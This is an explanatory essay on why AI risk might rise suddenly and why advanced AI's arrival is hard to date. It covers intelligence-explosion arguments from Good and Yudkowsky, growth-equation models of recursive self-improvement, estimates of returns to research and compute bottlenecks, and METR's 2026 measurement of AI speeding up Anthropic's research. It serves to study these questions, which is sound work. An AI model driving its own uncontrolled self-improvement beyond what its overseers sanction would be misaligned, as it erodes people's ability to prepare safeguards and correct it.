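# Why AI risk could rise suddenly, and why the arrival of advanced AI is hard to date

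## The two claims and where they came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people use their intelligence, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Some people who study its dangers make two claims. The first is that the risk could go from negligible to severe in a short time, perhaps within months. The second is that nobody can say with confidence when this will happen, even to the nearest decade. People usually make these claims together, but a person can accept either without the other, because how fast the risk rises is a separate question from when it does.

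### Ability, danger and speed

Ability is what an AI can do. Danger is how much harm could come of it, which depends on the AI's ability, who can use it, which machines and accounts it can reach, and how well people have protected whatever it might damage. Releasing a program that finds security holes in software doesn't make it more capable, but it lets many more people do harm with it. Conversely, if a company trained a far more capable system and kept it on an isolated machine, the danger to everyone outside would hardly change for a while. The current level of ability or danger is also a poor guide to how fast it is changing, because an AI can be weak but improving fast, or impressive but no longer improving.

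Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, describe how an AI ability comes to have consequences in stages. An AI with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, it comes into use in products and workplaces, and later still it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. AI could become dangerous before the last stage, and before it matches people across the board. Sarma and colleagues point out that less general systems might already pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

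Most of the debate's terms describe levels of ability. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, but writers define it more precisely in different ways. The RAND review lists eight definitions, among them an AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do, one that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could meet the least demanding of these definitions years before it met the most demanding. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

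*Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, so that each gain helps produce the next, and an *intelligence explosion* is the very rapid growth in ability that might follow. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The *arrival date* is when AI first reaches a stated level of ability, and people in the field often call forecasts of it "timelines". Stating the level matters because forecasts can seem to conflict when they predict different events. As the RAND review observes, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

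Human-level AI could arrive late and still be followed by a fast takeoff. Let H be the year in which AI reaches human level and S the year in which it reaches superintelligence, so that the length of takeoff is S − H. If H is 2090 and S is 2091, AI takes most of a century to reach human level and then one year to reach superintelligence. If H is 2030 and S is 2060, human-level AI comes soon, but superintelligence takes another three decades. Both histories are consistent, so evidence that AI is still far from human level is no evidence that takeoff will be slow.

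OpenAI's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes four possibilities, in which AGI arrives soon or much later and takeoff is slow or fast. Many at the company thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. A late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would leave more time to prepare, but they reasoned that an early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more unused computing power may be available by then (a "compute overhang"), which could speed up takeoff. So the arrival date (H) and the length of takeoff (S − H) are logically independent, but the same causes may affect both.

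### The argument

Put as premises, the case for acting early runs like this:

1. AI's ability, or the danger from it, may rise by a large amount in a short time.
2. Nobody can fix the date of that rise with confidence, even to within a decade or two.
3. Safeguards have a lead time: people need years to devise them, test them and put them in place.
4. Therefore people who wait for visible danger before they start may start too late.

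The conclusion depends on two lengths of time, the warning time W (from a recognised sign of severe danger to the danger itself) and the lead time L. Waiting for the sign works if W is at least as long as L and fails otherwise.

The combination of a sudden rise in risk and an unknown date is a problem because people have neither a date to plan around nor early enough signs to tell them when to begin work on safeguards. A sudden rise makes W short, but if people knew it was due in 2040 and safeguards took ten years, they could begin in 2030 without any sign. If they didn't know the date, they could still begin in time if the rise were slow enough for early signs to appear more than L years ahead.

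The argument depends more than readers tend to notice on how long safeguards take to develop. Hardly anyone would care about takeoff speeds if good safeguards took two weeks, but if they take decades, the argument holds even for someone who expects AI late. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicts human-level AI later than AI scientists generally did, and does not accept that AI ability grows exponentially in general. It still calls for research to begin at once, because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of study and coordination, much as managing climate change does.

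People who expect gradual change reject the opening premise, and OpenAI moved toward their view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company stopped expecting a single dramatic moment and came to see AGI as the outcome of steady, incremental improvement. It therefore preferred to learn about safety from hands-on experience with existing systems. This policy is sensible if each generation of AI is only a little more dangerous than the one before, because mistakes will be small and people can correct them before the next generation. But if one generation is much more dangerous than the last, people may learn the wrong lessons from their experience with the earlier one.

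Even if all the premises are true, they support only a "may" in the conclusion. They don't establish how likely a sudden rise is or whether early work would achieve anything. The people who first made the argument knew this, and they responded to it in different ways.

### From Turing to the Singularity Institute

The worry that machines might outthink people is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could still switch it off, Turing added, they should "feel greatly humbled". He called this a new danger. In the passage, Turing discusses how capable a machine might become, but not how quickly or when.

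Both claims come from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but going on to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage he expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that this would all happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave computers merely "fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar chores,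 but he thought there was probably no such ceiling.

Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concludes that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

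The opening steps of Good's argument are sound because they follow from the definition, but the argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that is better than people at design will design something better than people would have. This shows that a loop of improvement could exist, but not that each new machine would be as large an improvement as the one before, or that the work would go quickly.

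Good had become more careful about the date. He now thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces his note on the paper's origins, which dates the first draft to April 1963 and the final text to May 1964. Within about two years, his forecast had widened from a single year to a span of more than three decades, while the mechanism he described had barely changed. Both forecasts failed, which is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but not evidence either way about what would happen after that.

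Around the turn of the century, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the failure of past predictions is not a good reason to think AI will never arrive. He wrote that any picture of the world in 2050, then about fifty years away, that simply leaves out human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Uncertainty about the date is usually raised against people who confidently predict AI's arrival, but Bostrom raised it against people who felt sure that nothing would happen.

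Eliezer Yudkowsky linked the two claims to preparation. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In August 2006 he completed a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He had looked for major works on the subject to cite and found none.

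Yudkowsky took the idea of a self-improving machine from Good and argued that its intelligence might leap once it passed some threshold, much as a nuclear pile behaves differently once its chain reaction sustains itself. He gave three reasons for assuming that very large jumps are possible: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and he thought such jumps probable. Only the third is a prediction, so a reader who thinks a jump unlikely could still accept the first two as rules for engineers. He declined to give narrow confidence intervals, and asked that any plan built for a sudden jump leave people no worse off if none came.

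He was sceptical of everyone's predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. People can use statistics on asteroid strikes to estimate the small annual probability of a catastrophic one, but no such record exists for AI. Researchers had embarrassed the field by making promises they could not keep, and most observers concluded that AI must be hard. He agreed, but he also concluded that people very easily come to think they know far more about AI than they do. That is as much a reason to doubt a confident "not for a century" as a confident "within ten years". He added that nobody could rely on advance warning.

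Yudkowsky did have a rough number for the lead time. He cited a "ten-year rule" from research on expertise, according to which nobody performs outstandingly in any field without at least ten years of effort. If so, the people who might make AI safe would have to start training long before anyone urgently needed them, and money could not shorten that training. He predicted that a sudden grant of a hundred million dollars would mostly lead scientists to reword their existing proposals.

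Suppose someone in 2006 thought human-level AI might arrive in 2010 or in 2050. These dates are illustrative, but they suit the period. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007), a magazine report on the institute's second annual Singularity Summit, opened with "By 2030, or by 2050 at the latest". Under the ten-year rule, safety researchers would have had to start training in 2000 to be ready for AI in 2010, but could have waited until 2040 if it was coming in 2050. Starting in 2006 would therefore have been six years late or thirty-four years early, depending on which date was right.

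Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) made the institute's whole case in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They began by saying that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, then argued that it might be sudden. Better AI would speed progress because it would be better at research, while progress would slow as the easiest improvements ran out. They expected the first effect to outweigh the second. An AI with human-like research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

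In the section "Is Concern Premature?", they returned to the question of when human-level AI might arrive. Nobody knew how to build it, so nobody could be very confident of seeing it in the next few decades. But given better algorithms, faster hardware, enormous datasets and rising research budgets, nobody could rule it out either. They advised allowing for AI in the "medium term", and the evidence available in 2010 hardly supported a more precise estimate.

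An obvious objection was that people who know so little about future AI can't yet do anything useful about it. Yudkowsky took this seriously in his chapter, warning that premature work might produce "anti-science instead of science", but he replied that being unprepared for a problem does not make it go away. In 2010 he and his colleagues conceded more. They wrote that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risk as advanced AI came closer, and that for the time being people should concentrate on work whose benefits compound. This is a good reason to delay some kinds of work, but it does not weaken the case for training people early.

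Both claims are still made in much the same form. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and on its website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* says that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. But AI has become more capable. In December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, Sarma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had even odds of finishing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is an early and partial form of the loop that Good described.

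## How self-improvement could turn steady progress into a jump

Good's loop could run without producing a jump. If every round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last, the loop may stall. If the gains don't shrink but each round takes ten years, self-improvement could go on for a century without any sudden change.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky's main illustration of a sudden change is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that the pile's behaviour depends on one number, k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1, the point at which the reaction sustains itself, between the 56th and 57th layers of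 the pile. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. At each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept climbing. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, with the radiation doubling every two minutes.

If each atom that splits causes k others to split, the total number of splittings started by one atom is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. When k is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − k), so at k = 0.9994 the reaction stops after about 1,667 splittings. At k = 1.0006, which is only about a tenth of one percent higher and is the value Yudkowsky gives for the first self-sustaining run, the sum has no limit.

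For AI, let k be the number of further improvements, of about the same size, that each improvement directly leads to. If k is 0.5, every improvement that people make leads to one more in total. At 0.9 it leads to nine more, and at 0.99 to ninety-nine. While k is below 1, people still drive progress and AI multiplies what they do. Once k passes 1, progress continues even if people contribute nothing. So a small change in how much of the research AI can do might have a very large effect, although the approach to the threshold may be noticeable. The readings on Fermi's instruments levelled off higher each time, and if an AI company's k rose from 0.9 to 0.99, its progress would speed up about tenfold.

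Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Uranium atoms split the same way every time, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k would vary from one improvement to the next. He suggested considering the average k over many improvements.

A bigger difference is that Fermi could calculate k in advance from the measured properties of graphite and uranium, while nobody can do this for AI research. The comparison is therefore good evidence that such a loop can have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't indicate whether AI is near one.

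### How long a generation lasts

The pile also shows that a process can cross the threshold and still grow slowly. At k = 1.0006, the reaction took about 1,155 generations of splittings to double. It doubled every two minutes, so a generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Yet most neutrons in a graphite pile pass from one splitting to the next in roughly a thousandth of a second. If all of them had done so, the radiation would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds.

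A small minority of delayed neutrons slowed the pile. Around 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late, some 13 seconds after the splitting on average, as the fragments decay. Averaged over all the neutrons, this delay adds about 0.08 seconds, which is most of the average generation. Because k was so close to 1, the reaction depended on these few neutrons. Without them k would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If Fermi had pushed k much above 1.0065, the other neutrons could have kept the reaction going by themselves, and the radiation would have doubled in a fraction of a second.

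*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes the self-improvement loop that people most often have in mind. In this loop, AI takes over the research and engineering at a leading laboratory and improves the algorithms, the data and the later stages of training. The laboratory uses these improvements to develop better AI, which improves the algorithms again. The loop can run without new chip factories, but it still has slow steps, because each new system has to be trained and tested.

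In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of such a loop its generation time. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, takes months to yield benefits. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

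An AI that improved itself every few seconds would be alarming if that loop could keep itself going, but Ord doubts that it could. He thinks a model redesigning its own scaffold will find some improvements, but the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains will soon run out unless the model changes too. If he is right, the fast loops, like the fast neutrons in Fermi's pile, can't sustain growth by themselves, and growth has to wait for the training runs. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

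### The growth equation

Economists who study the software loop mostly use an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe economic growth. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give it in this form, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by only 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

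Most versions of the model measure A by efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Better software adds research labour, which speeds progress up (λ), and it also means that people or machines have already found the easier ideas, which slows progress down (β). If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates.

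Suppose that A starts at 1 and is initially growing at a proportional rate of 1 per year, which would multiply it by 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant. With λ − β = 0.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², with t in years. Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. With λ − β = 0.1, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the model diverges after ten years. With λ − β = −0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)². A keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

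| λ − β | First doubling | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 months | 4.0 | 400 | Diverges at 2 years |
| 0.1 | 8.0 months | 2.9 | 8.2 | Diverges at 10 years |
| 0 | 8.3 months | 2.7 | 6.7 | About 22,000 after 10 years |
| −0.5 | 9.9 months | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 after 10 years |

The first doubling takes between seven and ten months in every case, so someone with rough measurements would struggle to tell the cases apart. Over the eleven months after the first year, A grows from 4 to 400 in one case and less than doubles in another. The equation is smooth, so a jump like this can happen without a sudden discovery.

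Ord warns against extrapolating from an early measurement of λ − β, because the exponents may change. Whether growth diverges depends on the entire relationship between A and its rate of growth, so later returns can offset strong or weak returns now. He would treat a period of accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

### Why nothing reaches infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same accelerating kind to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recount, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It had matched past growth quite well, but it stopped fitting when people began to have fewer children.

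Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models expects AI to become infinitely capable. They treat the date of divergence as a point by which some factor the model leaves out must have become dominant. One such factor is a ceiling on capability. Even the best possible algorithm can get only so much performance out of a chip, and an AI that lacks data about a subject may stay poor at it however efficient it becomes. Ord adds that an intelligence explosion might stall well below any ultimate limit because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

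The other obstacle is time. Ord proves that if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, say a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. A can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and the whole series would be over in four years. In practice the series would stop early, because nobody knows how to build a new generation of chips in a few hours. Likewise, when Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the growth equation, A no longer diverges, although it still grows faster than any exponential.

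In the worked case with λ − β = 0.5, A takes about three weeks to double from 100 to 200. If every round of improvement needed a three-month training run, a single round would have to multiply A many times over to match the equation, and soon no round could multiply it enough.

Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate human researchers can manage. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, until the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth then continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off near some ceiling. These limits don't make the process safe. Ord points out that even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

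### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually express the balance between λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is above 1 exactly when λ − β is positive. To estimate r, they look at a period when software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew. In the growth equation, progress stays steady only if the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, and r then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

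In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. They combined this range with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. A reader objected that half the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The objection is fair. The calculation shows what such a wide range for r implies about the pace of progress, but it doesn't help establish the actual value of r.

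In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large and the ranges included values below 1.

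The researchers admit that counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. So they also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that computing spending grew at about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1, all as continuous rates. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew at about 1.15 a year, which makes r about 0.96. This measure omits academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so the true value of r may be higher. It also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, and they think the evidence for that is quite weak.

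A later estimate comes from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. According to Li and colleagues, its central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. With the starting growth rate of 1 per year used above, the model would diverge after about two and a half years. Li and colleagues instead start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and get about 17 months, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast.

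Even a reliable value of r would not be enough to date an explosion. Suppose r were 1.39 but β were only 0.25. Then λ − β would be about 0.1, and the model would take ten years to diverge instead of two and a half. Dividing one growth rate by another gives only the ratio of λ to β, so we can learn much less from steady past progress about how soon an explosion would come than about whether one would come.

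### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified their central assumption, which is that AI's ability will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and thinks that most of the evidence points the other way. Research usually gets harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in intelligence. For example, computers have become exponentially faster for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly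 in a straight line.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves determine whether progress accelerates, because the growth equation already includes them as β. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in researchers gives an r of about 5. So returns were far above the threshold even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Chips are an unusually favourable case, however. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than productivity, which gives an r below 1. Neither figure measures r for AI software.

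The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that Elo, the standard chess rating, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds that one player beats another. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The same progress therefore looks steady on one scale and explosive on the other, and it's unclear which is the more natural measure of intelligence. Neither scale indicates how much an AI contributes to further research, which is the relevant measure for the software loop.

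These replies do not refute Thorstad's point about the burden of proof. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they support neither Good's certainty nor a confident dismissal of an explosion.

### Compute and experiments

The growth equation above assumes that more AI researchers can always do more research, even with the same number of chips. But AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more computing power than before, many of them might be stuck waiting to run their experiments.

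Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If σ is above 1, enough clever thinking can replace experiments. If it is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer of the two holds back the other. A common formula for research output is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Start with K and L both equal to 1, so that output is 1, then let L grow without limit while K stays the same. If ρ is negative, output never exceeds 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32, which fits the figure in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. With ρ = −1 the limit is 2. As σ approaches zero the limit falls to 1, and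 the extra researchers achieve nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on research computing and wages to make the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Their baseline model suggested that computing power and labour are strong substitutes, in which case a shortage of chips might not stop an explosion. A second version of the model accounted for the increasing computing power needed each year to run experiments at the scale of the most advanced models. In that version σ was close to zero, suggesting that a shortage of chips might stop an explosion after all. Which version is more accurate depends on whether researchers can learn what matters from small experiments or have to run large ones.

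Those who expect an explosion reply that the ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed by several orders of magnitude. If research needed both in fixed proportions, a shortage of one or the other should have halted progress by now. This is a strong argument against a bottleneck on computing power in general, but a weaker one against a bottleneck on large experiments, because large experiments have grown along with the supply of chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research that supports those who doubt an explosion. In that research, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale tend to take the most computing power to find and check.

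Ho and Whitfill also work out an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but helps less when computing power stays fixed. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, the effective r falls to a third of its original value. This brings all their own estimates below 1. The central value of 1.39 from the 2026 working paper would fall to 0.46, and only an original r above 3 would be enough for an explosion.

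Human labour could also be a bottleneck. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most ten times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of human labour alongside shortages of computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. Making AI more efficient doesn't remove the human part, but making it more capable might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately, with one parameter for how much advances in technology increase the research each chip can do and another for how much they shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Most models in this debate cover only efficiency gains. Ho and Whitfill observe that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect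 on the world. Greater intelligence might therefore raise returns well above the estimates, though it may be much harder to increase than efficiency.

The supply of chips could also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth diverge within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation advances fast enough. An explosion that depends on new factories and revenue would still be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would give people years to react, while a purely software explosion might give them months.

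More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily make each one faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who differ only in how well they choose which hypothesis to test, with every test taking a fixed time. A researcher who picks the best available hypothesis nine times in ten can finish at most nine times as fast as one who does so one time in ten and otherwise chooses at random. When tests took a hundred times as long, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker where all the tests are digital. AI research is mostly digital, but its largest training runs still take months, so it falls somewhere between his quick and slow cases.

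Better data could narrow the dispute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power matters less. But checking this at the scale of the most advanced models would require a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford.

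## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Until recently, most evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research came from asking the people who used it, and their judgments were unreliable. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial with software developers (METR, 2025). The developers took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools were making them faster.

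The tools have improved much since then. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, still thought the figure implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, given standard economic assumptions. Neither figure measures how much faster the models themselves were improving, which the self-improvement loop depends on.

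### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly at Anthropic. Its staff studied the company's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could see, among other things, test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of algorithms over time, headcount and staff surveys, according to its own list, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In return for this access, Anthropic could black out any non-public information before publication.

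METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Points on such an index have no obvious meaning on their own. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting them into a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Each doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success has come with a gain of about five points. If that rule still holds, a model that gains points twice as fast doubles its time horizon in half the time.

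Most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a little wider than the index's confidence interval, as one would expect, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in estimating how fast the scores rose, and not doubts about the index itself.

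The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic had earlier put the speedup at 1.7 in a document on its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The unreleased models make it harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the released models alone.

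### Compute and the 80 percent guess

An AI's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the software. Anthropic has increased its training compute for years, which explains part of both the old pace and the new one. Training compute could explain the change in pace only if it had started growing faster than before. METR had the company's own figures and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

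That leaves better algorithms, better data and better use of the machines, but it doesn't show why these improved faster. A company can also improve them without AI, by hiring people, buying data or running more experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because METR excluded only one input. Imas and Garicano left open how much of the gain came from AI.

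According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, then on the simplest reading AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2, so AI would be multiplying the company's progress by about 1.7.

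### Why twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If people work twelve times as fast, it seems odd that their models improve only twice as fast.

Part of the explanation may be that the twelve is too high. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, objecting to its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noting how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An engineer who builds ten small tools in a day with AI might honestly report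 a tenfold gain even if nine of them had little value.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to staff reports of a fourfold gain in April 2026. It uses a stricter standard, "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration means that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considered an acceleration that large very unlikely at the time.

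Even if the figure of twelve is accurate, it could be consistent with the figure of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much extra labour would produce it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

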